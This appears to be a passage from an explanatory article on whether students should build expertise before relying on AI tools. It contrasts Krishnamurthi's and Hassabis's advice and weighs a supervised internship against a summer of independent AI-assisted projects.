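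In *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* (2026), Shriram Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University, notes that much of the excitement about AI comes from people over 40, who already know a great deal and have years of unfinished ideas to try. He tells students that the purpose of college is to become, mentally, "as close to middle-aged as possible", by which he means acquiring enough depth, through long practice, to sense when something is wrong. He warns that people who use AI without that depth can fail without knowing it.

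Krishnamurthi had used AI agents intensively for about eight months and ranked them among the most exciting programming tools he had seen in 40 years. He would disagree with Hassabis's Davos advice mainly about order, because he wants students to build depth first, while Hassabis wants undergraduates to master the tools now. Students can do some of both, since the experiments suggest that AI can help people build knowledge when they use it for explanations.

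### Choosing between them

A student who has to choose between a paid internship with good supervision and a summer alone with AI tools should usually take the internship. The student can still use the tools in the evenings, and many employers will let interns use them at work. The internship can also lead to a permanent job, which matters more when there are fewer openings for beginners.

The choice is closer when the internship is poor. The private equity intern in Houston who gave 90% of his work to Claude probably learned little from that work, although he gained contacts and a line on his résumé. Before accepting a place, a student could ask who will review their work and how many of last year's interns got jobs. An unpaid placement with no supervisor and no prospect of a job may well be worth less than a summer spent building something.

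Hassabis's advice is good for students with no offer, and it may be worth following before they have sent 200 applications, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. Some of that time might be better spent on a project for someone who will use it, such as a shop owner who needs a better way to track stock. The owner's complaints would provide some of the feedback that an intern gets from a supervisor, and a satisfied owner could vouch for the student's reliability. This is an inference from what employers say they want, since none of these experiments followed students into jobs.

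Someone who can do both should learn enough about AI to apply for the internships that ask for it, then use the internship to learn what good work looks like. When time allows, it makes sense to try a task before asking AI for help, and to ask for an explanation before the answer. Doing a similar task without AI every week or two is also worthwhile, because people who have just had its help often misjudge how much they have learned.
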